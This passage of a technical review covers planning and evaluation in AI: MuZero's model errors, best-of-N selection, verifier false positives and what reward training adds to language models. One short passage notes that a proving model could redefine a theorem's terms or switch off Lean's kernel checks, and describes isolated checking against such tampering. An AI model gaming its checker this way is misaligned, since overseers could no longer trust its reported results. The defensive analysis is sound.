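The experiment with the real environment removed prediction errors but left evaluation errors. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) did roughly the opposite in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. To test the learned model by itself, they removed the value function from the search and evaluated each new state by playing random actions inside the model.

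First, they measured how accurately the model predicts the total reward from a sequence of actions. For the agent's own behavior, the errors grew with the number of steps, so the model isn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data. For other behavior, the errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. On the first two tasks, early models also predicted the wrong rewards for the better policies that the same agent learned later. A search is unlikely to discover a better policy if the model's reward predictions for it are wrong.

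Then they let the agents plan with and without the policy prior:

| Task | Learned model, no prior | Learned model with prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Works to some extent, but much worse than with the real environment | Better than the policy alone |
| Landing | Fails | Better than the policy alone |
| Breakout | Fails | No better than the policy alone |

In the cart-and-pole task, He and colleagues also found that the model's errors along the paths the search explored were smaller with the prior than without it. The prior therefore keeps the search among actions whose results the model predicts well, in addition to saving time. The random playouts make this a harsh test because they lead the model into unfamiliar sequences whichever prior the search uses. MuZero's normal search, which stops and uses the value function instead, should be less affected.

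Averaging also gives some protection if the errors are in different directions. Guei and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero's predicted values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so an average over many predicted steps was more accurate than a single prediction. In Pong, the errors were mostly in the same direction, and averaging made no difference. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

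### Planning with continuous actions

A robot's action might be a set of forces for its joints, which can take infinitely many values. A search can't try them all, so it can choose only from candidates that some component proposes. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on recordings of simulated robots, the policy was unlikely to propose the recorded action, so the search would not have evaluated it and the policy would not have learned it. They solved this by adding the recorded action to the candidates with a prior of 25%.

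Later experiments with TD-MPC2, whose actions are also continuous, found value errors in unfamiliar situations too. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy earned in *TD-M(PC)²*. The estimates were too high by 15% for a hopping robot with four action dimensions, 231% for a dog with 36, and 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid tasks with 61.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the planner, which chooses the actions during training. The planner avoids bad situations that the policy alone would get into, so the agent never collects the data that would correct its value estimates there. They reduced the errors by keeping the policy close to the planner's past actions, which more than doubled the average return on 14 humanoid tasks. A policy that only imitated the planner did almost as well on the two tasks where they tried it.

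The planner can perform well despite bad values because it relies on them less. With a perfect model and a perfect planner, a bound that Lin and colleagues adapt from earlier work limits the loss from planning $H$ steps ahead to

$$\frac{2\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the value function. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 198 times $\varepsilon$ with one step, 65 times with three and 19 times with ten. But a real model's errors grow with every step, so looking further ahead replaces one source of error with another.

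*Dream-MPC* (May 2026) reports a problem with training TD-MPC2 without planning. When tested on a much stronger agent's actions in a running task for the simulated dog, the value function gave nearly the same low value to every episode. Training with planning made the errors much smaller. The planner's data thus improve the agent's estimates for good actions, but its estimates for the policy's own mistakes stay poor.

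Another way to limit the damage is to check a plan before acting on it. *Second Thoughts* (2026) describes an agent for robot manipulation with a gate that decides which planned actions to accept. The agent averaged 0.53 across three tasks with the gate and 0.32 without it. The gate helped most in assembly (0.75 against 0.29) and made hand insertion slightly worse (0.49 against 0.53). Planning less did not substitute for checking, since the average fell to 0.16 when the planner was active about half as often.

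### New mazes and changed physics

Nearly all these agents learned a single task and were tested on it. Most of the environments were fully observable and deterministic, and MuZero's dynamics function predicts one next state instead of probabilities for several. Staying close to familiar actions does little harm under these conditions, but in a new situation the prior may prune the best action.

Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Planning with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But their scores leveled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the task, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Search with perfect predictions could not make up for a policy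 and value function that didn't work well in new mazes.

An agent's world model can fail when the physics changes, even if the goal stays the same. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) describes an agent that plans with a learned model and a separate reward function. The researchers changed the environment's dynamics and kept the reward function fixed. In their examples, the old model predicted a higher return for the plan that did worse in the real environment. After they updated only the next-state predictor, the agent ranked the plans correctly again.

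## Language models: producing a correct answer and picking it out

A language model can benefit from evaluation without a search tree. The model acts as the policy and writes many complete answers to the same question, with some randomness in each, and a separate evaluator picks one to return. Researchers can replace either the model or the evaluator and keep the other, so this setting gives some of the cleanest measurements of how much each contributes.

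### Coverage and selection accuracy

To return a correct answer, the system has to produce one and then pick it. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, and selection accuracy is how often the system picks a correct answer when it has one. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, multiplies the two:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selection accuracy}$$

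If each sample is independently correct with probability $p$, coverage after $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 2%, 100 samples give 87% coverage. If the selector picks a correct answer 40% of the time when there is one, the system solves 35% of problems. A perfect selector would add 52 percentage points, but unlimited sampling would add only five if selection accuracy stayed at 40%.

A better selector usually costs more to run, which leaves less money for samples. In Emadi's example, each sample costs 1 unit and is correct 20% of the time, and the budget is 12 units. With a selector that costs 0.1 per sample and has a selection accuracy of 65%, the system can afford ten samples, which gives 89% coverage and 58% success. With a selector that costs 0.8 per sample and has 95% accuracy, it can afford only six samples. Coverage drops to 74%, but success rises to 70%.

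Multiplying average coverage by average selection accuracy can give the wrong success rate when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose coverage and selection accuracy are both 100% on half the problems, and 50% and 10% on the other half. The system succeeds on 52.5% of all problems, but multiplying the two averages gives about 41%. The product is correct for a whole benchmark only if selection accuracy is the share of *covered* problems on which the system picks a correct answer.

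### Repeated sampling in 2024

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, kept rising as the number of samples per problem grew from one to 10,000. The rise is much more sudden on a single problem. If each sample has a probability $p$ of 2% of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct goes from 18% with 10 samples to 87% with 100. Coverage of a whole benchmark rises more gradually because $p$ varies widely between problems, so each increase in the number of samples solves some more of them.

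On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. With five attempts per issue, DeepSeek solved 29.6% for $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, solved 26.7% with one attempt for $51, using the same tools.

Software comes with tests that can recognize a working solution. For mathematics word problems, Brown and colleagues had to rely on majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, and on a reward model, which either scored the answers or weighted the votes. These methods leveled off somewhere between 100 and several hundred samples. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct on problems from the MATH benchmark, with the selection method that gained most from extra samples:

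| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Success rate | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| Selection accuracy (success rate divided by coverage) | 49% | 42% |

The model eventually produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but the extra 9,900 samples raised voting's success rate by less than one point. Voting picks the most common answer, and drawing more samples won't make a correct answer the most common if it turns up only once in a thousand.

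Some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses, which no evaluator could be expected to pick out. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to grade-school problems. Over 90% had sound reasoning, which a better evaluator could have detected. Luck is a bigger problem on multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses at random among four options reaches 94% coverage in ten samples.

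### Picking the highest score

Best-of-$N$ selection samples $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive how much this helps if true quality $G$ and score $P$ are normally distributed. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Quality then splits into a part that the score reflects and a part that it misses:

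$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

Here $Z$ is noise with mean 0 that is independent of the scores. The selector sees only the scores, so picking the highest one has no effect on $Z$, which still averages 0 for the chosen answer. The expected quality of that answer is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho \times \mathbb{E}[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)]$$

A random sample has an average quality of 0, so the gain from selection is the correlation times the expected maximum of $N$ scores.

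| Samples | Expected maximum, and gain with a perfect scorer | Gain with $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

The gains are in standard deviations of quality. Each tenfold increase in samples adds less than the one before, while doubling the correlation $\rho$ doubles the gain at any number of samples. A scorer with $\rho = 0.5$ needs about 570 samples to match the gain a perfect scorer gets from 10.

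Real scorers can do much better or much worse than this model predicts. In a task where the candidates were short programs, Reddy and Karmakar's scorer had a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality, but with 4,096 samples it achieved only 32% of what a perfect scorer did. Language models that judged code had a correlation of only 0.12, yet achieved 74% with 32 samples. The correlation describes all the candidates, whereas best-of-$N$ depends only on the highest-scoring ones, so a judge can order bad answers almost at random and still put a good one first. A version of the formula based on ranks predicted the judges' results with a median error of about 4%.

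Under the normal model, a noisy scorer only slows the improvement. In practice, quality can also fall while the score keeps rising, a problem covered in a separate section below.

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither voting nor best-of-$N$ is guaranteed to improve with more samples. Voting can fail even when an exact reward model weights the votes, if a wrong answer is common enough. Best-of-$N$ fails because a reward model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about rare answers, and with enough samples one of those answers will appear and get the top score. MuZero's value function caused the same problem when breadth-first search used it to evaluate actions that the policy rarely took.

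Di and colleagues discard answers that occur rarely and then pick the remaining answer with the highest reward. Like the policy prior in MuZero, this frequency cutoff keeps the evaluator away from candidates it is likely to misjudge. It also has the same drawback, because a correct answer below the cutoff is lost. They prove that their rule's guarantee holds for any number of samples large enough for the correct answer to appear regularly.

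### Combining weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus success rate. The gap was 57 points for Llama on the MATH problems at 10,000 samples. The paper's method, Weaver, first released in June 2025, narrows the gap by combining many imperfect verifiers, which are reward models and language models prompted to act as judges.

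Weaver started with 33 verifiers, whose success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. A plain average counts the worst verifier as much as the best. Weights learned from labeled answers did up to 11.2 points better than the average, but labels are expensive. Weaver instead estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose half of the answers are correct, three verifiers are each equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and their errors are independent. Two verifiers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ then agree with probability

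$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the only accuracies above one half that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. This calculation requires no labeled answers. If B and C accept an answer and A rejects it, the odds that it is correct are $\tfrac{1}{9} \times 4 \times \tfrac{7}{3}$, or about even, although a majority vote would accept it. Weaver solves a more general version of this problem and uses labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often answers are correct.

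With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct writing the answers, Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, 14.5 points better than returning the first answer and about as good as o3-mini, an OpenAI model with extra training in reasoning. Llama itself stayed the same. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a 13.5-point improvement over majority voting, which comes from better evaluation, since majority voting also uses many samples.

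The assumption of independent errors is doubtful. Reward models often share biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and two verifiers with the same bias agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain. The method would then give both too much weight.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a single network with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%. For these tasks, picking out a good answer took a much smaller network than writing one, once the large verifiers had provided the training scores.

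### The ceiling set by false positives

A verifier can also judge answers one at a time. The system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer, and returns that one. Suppose the generator is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If a generator is right 2% of the time, 10,000 samples contain 200 right answers and 9,800 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones will accept all 200 right answers and 490 wrong ones, so only 29% of the answers it accepts are right.

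| Maximum attempts | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 93.1% |
| 10 | 14.8% | 36.3% | 48.9% |
| 100 | 29.0% | 71.0% | 0.1% |

With more attempts, the system returns an answer more often, but the answers it returns are no more likely to be right. Even if computation is free, another attempt is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than 0.41 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier would have to accept only 0.23% of wrong answers instead of 5%, or, with the same verifier, the generator would have to be right 31% of the time.

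*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of simple programming tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, and much larger sets of hidden tests determined whether accepted programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One accepted program also converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

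Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For many models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so resampling could never raise them to GPT-4o's level. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, because easy problems drop out after a few attempts and the hard ones remain. The formula doesn't predict this rise for a single problem. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models compared.

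The size of these effects depends on the tests, and a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the problem. For some model families, the share of wrong programs rose only slowly.

The ceiling also affects how to read the rise to 56% on SWE-bench Lite, because the same tests picked the solutions and graded them, so a wrong fix that passed counted as a success. Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. These rejections do less harm because the system can usually try again.

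### Which answers are easy to check

The shares $s$ and $f$ depend on the problem and the generator as well as the verifier. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Verifiers accepted more of the right answers when the problem was easy, perhaps because a verifier that tries to solve a hard problem itself often gets it wrong and then rejects a correct solution. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they rejected, but the mistakes of strong generators were harder to catch.

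Models that were better at solving problems were generally better verifiers, but mainly on problems of medium difficulty. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. Weak generators benefited more, and when GPT-4o filtered their answers, the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%.

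Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives with weaker models, which is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding because the two papers measured different rates. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong, while Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that were accepted. Suppose a weak generator is right 20% of the time and the verifier accepts 5% of its mistakes, while a strong one is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 20% of its mistakes. If the verifier accepts all right answers, about 17% of the weak generator's accepted answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong one's, even though the strong generator's mistakes are four times as likely to be accepted.

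Verifiers also differ in whether they score the whole answer or each step. An outcome verifier, which scores the whole answer, may reward a correct result that the model reached by faulty reasoning, while a step-by-step verifier can locate the error. According to Reddy and Karmakar, earlier work found that reward models trained on steps did better on hard mathematics than those trained only on outcomes.

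Proofs need this kind of checking most, because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a step-by-step verifier that caught the fatal error in all 10 invalid proofs it examined. The verifiers it was compared with confidently accepted some of them. It passed 8 of 11 valid proofs, and the other three relied on conventions that experts take for granted. In one, the stated condition on a matrix allowed zeros on the diagonal, which would make a later division impossible, but experts in the area assume the diagonal has no zeros. Ten invalid proofs are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since a verifier that misses a quarter of all errors would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

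### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

A model can check arithmetic by doing it again, but if it never learned the score of a basketball game, more thinking won't help it judge whether a proposed score is right. How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one therefore depends on what the model has memorized.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize the correct answer before they could produce it. With more training, the gap between the two abilities usually disappeared as both approached their maximum.

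Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For widely reported facts, the models were good at both producing and checking answers. For obscure ones they were bad at both, and the advantage of checking was largest for facts in between. GPT 5.4 could state the score of a basketball game from around 2013 about half the time. If it checks the correct score and an incorrect one for such a game, it accepts only the correct one in 70% of cases, only the incorrect one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

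Across all three subjects, GPT 5.4 produced the right value 45% of the time and judged proposed values correctly 73% of the time. This comparison makes checking look better than it is, because random guessing would be right about half of the proposals but would almost never produce the correct closing price.

Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at producing them. They think this is because the model had seen those facts often enough. They also cite work by Peter West and colleagues on other kinds of tasks, where models sometimes seemed better at producing answers than at judging them.

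Models' ability to check answers can also lag behind their ability to produce them when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to a question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one when checking. More reasoning didn't reliably improve how well models checked facts. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT 5.4 mini accepted more correct values (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer incorrect ones (43%, down from 54%).

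### Formal and informal proofs

In formal mathematics the verifier makes practically no mistakes. A proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is code. A small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts the proof only if the steps establish the theorem as stated. Selection accuracy is then 100%, and success depends entirely on coverage.

Coverage can still be very low. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen as the most interesting and apparently difficult of those still open in August 2026. By then, AI had solved some famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none. The scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model that finds a correct argument also has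 to write it in Lean, sometimes after rebuilding standard results that Lean's library lacks.

An exact checker also needs protection from the system it checks. A model could redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel's checks in its own copy of Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore checked each proof in a separate environment against a trusted copy of the statement.

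Even then, the trusted statement may not match what mathematicians meant. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists errors of this kind in a public collection of formalized problems. One statement required a single number that would work for every $N$, although the quantity depends on $N$. A version of the Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions left out a necessary assumption. The kernel would check a proof of either statement correctly, but it would be checking a proof of the wrong problem.

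Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language, where it is often hard to tell how good the generator is. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project that applied AI screening and then expert review to 700 Erdős problems labeled "open", which led to 13 results. Some of these were solutions the AI found in the existing literature, and the labels were not always reliable, so the results don't mean that the AI solved 13 out of 700 open problems.

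*QED* (2026) reports separate figures for the generator and the verifier of a system that works on research problems. The generator wrote 214 candidate proofs for 18 projects. The verifier, a language model, accepted 17 of the proofs (8%), and experts in the relevant fields confirmed all 17. This suggests the verifier rarely accepts a bad proof, but the count doesn't include good proofs it may have rejected.

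A less strict verifier accepts more answers and makes more mistakes. The verifier in *Theoria* (2026) certified 105 answers on a set of 185 expert-level questions from many subjects, and 96 of the 105 were correct, an error rate of 8.6% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 15%). QED's verifier made no errors, but it accepted only 17 proofs, so its true error rate could be as high as 16%.

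## What reward training adds to a pretrained language model

Pretraining produces a base model by teaching a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Reward training then applies reinforcement learning to the base model. It samples the model's answers, scores them with a checker or a reward model, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The checker or reward model is the evaluator, so comparing the model before and after reward training is one way to measure what the evaluator adds.

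### Multiplying by reward

Developers often penalize the model for moving away from the base model. For a given question, let $p_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of answer $y$, $q(y)$ the trained model's, and $R(y)$ the reward. Training then tries to maximize

$$\sum_y q(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows as their predictions differ more. The penalty strength $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

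Imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so $R(y) - \beta \ln\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for $q$, and requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives

$$q(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}$$

The optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty strength $\beta$, then rescales. Suppose a correct answer has probability 1% and earns a reward of 1, all other answers earn 0, and $\beta = 0.2$. The correct answer's factor is $e^5$, or about 148, so its weight rises from 0.01 to 1.48, while the total weight of the other answers stays at 0.99. Its new probability is 1.48/2.47, or about 60%.

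| Original probability | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Exactly zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rare answer can therefore suddenly become common as the penalty weakens. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that such a jump can look like a new ability even when training has only amplified an existing one.

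The last row of the table hardly matters in practice, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability. Li and Liu therefore ask which answers a model can reach with a realistic number of samples. The formula assumes that training can weigh all possible answers, but real training uses only the answers it samples. GRPO, the method used in most of the experiments below, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the answers fail, every reward equals the average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the question then contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. With eight samples per group, an answer with a probability of one in a million would turn up in about one group in 125,000.

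### The reward that a policy implies

The formula also works in reverse:

$$R(y) = \beta \ln\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

Anyone who has the model from before and after reward training can compute, up to a constant for each question, a reward function for which the trained model is optimal. Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to avoid training a separate reward model. It uses pairs of answers that people have compared, and assumes that they prefer answer A to answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))})$, where $R$ is the reward. Both answers respond to the same question, so the unknown constant cancels. The developer can adjust the language model directly until its implied rewards fit the comparisons.

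If training raises the probability of answer A from 2% to 6% and lowers that of answer B from 4% to 3%, the implied difference in reward is $\beta(\ln 3 - \ln 0.75) = \beta \ln 4$. With $\beta = 0.5$, people should prefer A two times out of three, and with $\beta = 1$, four times out of five. The strength of the implied preference therefore depends on $\beta$, which can't be determined from the two models. Implied rewards also can't be compared across questions, because each question has its own constant.

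A model trained only to imitate demonstrations also has an implied reward, which Li and Liu derive. They caution that imitation training doesn't construct or optimize this reward. An implied reward is therefore not evidence that the network computes one.

Just as a bettor's choices about rain revealed only the product of probability and utility, a trained model reveals only the product of $p_0$ and $e^{R/\beta}$. We can divide out $p_0$ if the developer has kept the base model. But to recover the reward, we also have to assume that training reached the optimum, which is an assumption about the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If training stopped early, the implied reward will differ from the one the developer used.

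Direct preference optimization is also limited in practice because it relies on a fixed set of comparisons, which doesn't adapt as the model changes (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). If the model starts to write answers unlike any in that set, nothing in the training corrects them.

### Base models catch up

Researchers disagree about whether reward training creates abilities or only selects from what pretraining already supplies. If it only selects, a base model with enough samples should solve whatever the trained model solves. Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing the share of problems that base and trained models solved at least once in a given number of samples. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), they found that models trained with six different algorithms beat their base models when both had few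 samples, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of samples. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports that problems only the trained model solved made up at most 1% of two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 samples per problem.

The reweighting formula explains why base models catch up with reward-trained models, but not why they overtake them. When correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimum never lowers the chance of a correct answer on any question, so coverage can't fall. Any loss of coverage must come from real training falling short of that optimum, for example because it samples few answers and uses the same weights for every question.

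*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reward training makes success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.2%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99.7% to 70%.

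Coverage can also overstate the base model's ability, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports that before reward training, one model answered 48% of 50 hard problems correctly at least once, but supported a correct answer with valid reasoning on only 16% of the 50.

### Which changes produce the gain

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues found 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reward training. The original model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times per problem. This shows why a model should not be judged by one attempt. But a single sample was already correct 23.5% of the time and eight samples solved 78% of the problems, so the result is weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never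 solves.

In another small model, much of the early gain came from better formatting. Short training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Du and colleagues raised the original model's share to a similar 19.2% by taking a few internal features that training had strengthened and adding them to its activations. Longer training did improve reasoning, with accuracy regardless of format rising from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps.

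The most detailed intervention experiments are in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared a four-billion-parameter base model with its reward-trained version on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model wrote the answers, but the researchers substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. They replaced only about 4% of tokens.

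| How the model writes its answer | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same start, then the base model's own favorite token wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Trained model's favorite token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The substituted tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain, and the single word "Alright", which the trained model usually begins with, recovered 35%. A few tokens can have large effects because the base model continues from each one. The combined answers were almost twice as long as the base model's. The trained model also writes "Wait" much more often than the base model, but inserting that word by rule more than halved accuracy. Choosing the right moment to stop and check apparently helps, as do many choices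 of ordinary words.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that uses no reward and favors answers the base model already finds likely. It recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on an easier benchmark but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The base model's confidence is thus a poor substitute for an evaluator on hard problems, although some of the failure may be because the method left more answers unfinished.

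With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The two combined solved 67.5%. This lead is statistically significant over the trained model but falls just short of significance over the base model. So the trained model's choices can help with more problems than its own coverage suggests.

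Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. When the limit on answer length was tight, 82% of the change came from whether the model finished in time. With enough room, most of the gain came from being right more reliably. Yang counted a problem as newly reachable if the starting model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. After subtracting the problems that only the starting model could solve, newly reachable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, five held up after more sampling and a closer reading. But all the starting models could already reason at length and had learned from stronger models' solutions, so reward training may have had less to add.

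Reward training also seems to amplify stylistic habits learned in pretraining. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports that the word "wait" became two and a half times as frequent in one model whose base model already used it. In another model, whose base model never used the word in the samples tested, "wait" appeared only four times in 2.4 million tokens while the score on mathematics problems rose from 10.8% to 91.4%.

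### Agents that search

The evidence that reward training adds new abilities comes mostly from tasks with several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions required two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then looking up the director's nationality. On 100 of these, with 64 attempts each, the trained agent solved 81 and the base model 77. The trained agent solved five problems that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved. With a single attempt, the base model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% against 33.5%, so the trained agent took the lead as the number of attempts grew, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

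Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward training expands what agents can do, but their evidence is weak. Only the trained model solved five of the problems, and only the base model solved one. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those six problems, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. The base model also has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts at a problem it solves in 1% of attempts.

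The comparison with imitation is stronger. A third model learned from expert demonstrations for the same 200 training problems. Only the reward-trained agent solved nine of the hardest questions, and only the imitator solved one other. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to reward training making the base model's successful strategies more probable. If they are right, the expansion they report is itself a result of reweighting.

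### Composed skills and curricula

A model can gain a new skill by getting better at steps it could already sometimes do. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the rate for the whole problem to 17%. They trained models only on single steps in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five steps. The success rate on the chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

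Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the sampling budget. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and 91% in 1,000. But the reweighting formula applies to one question at a time, and no one rewarded these models for solving chains, so the improvement on chains came from generalization.

A test from November 2026 separated the parts from the whole more strictly. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models learned both almost perfectly, but when they had to combine them in sequences of two to four operations, they failed all 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Reward training on such sequences then gave these results:

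| Model | Examples of combinations seen first | One attempt, before and after | 64 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

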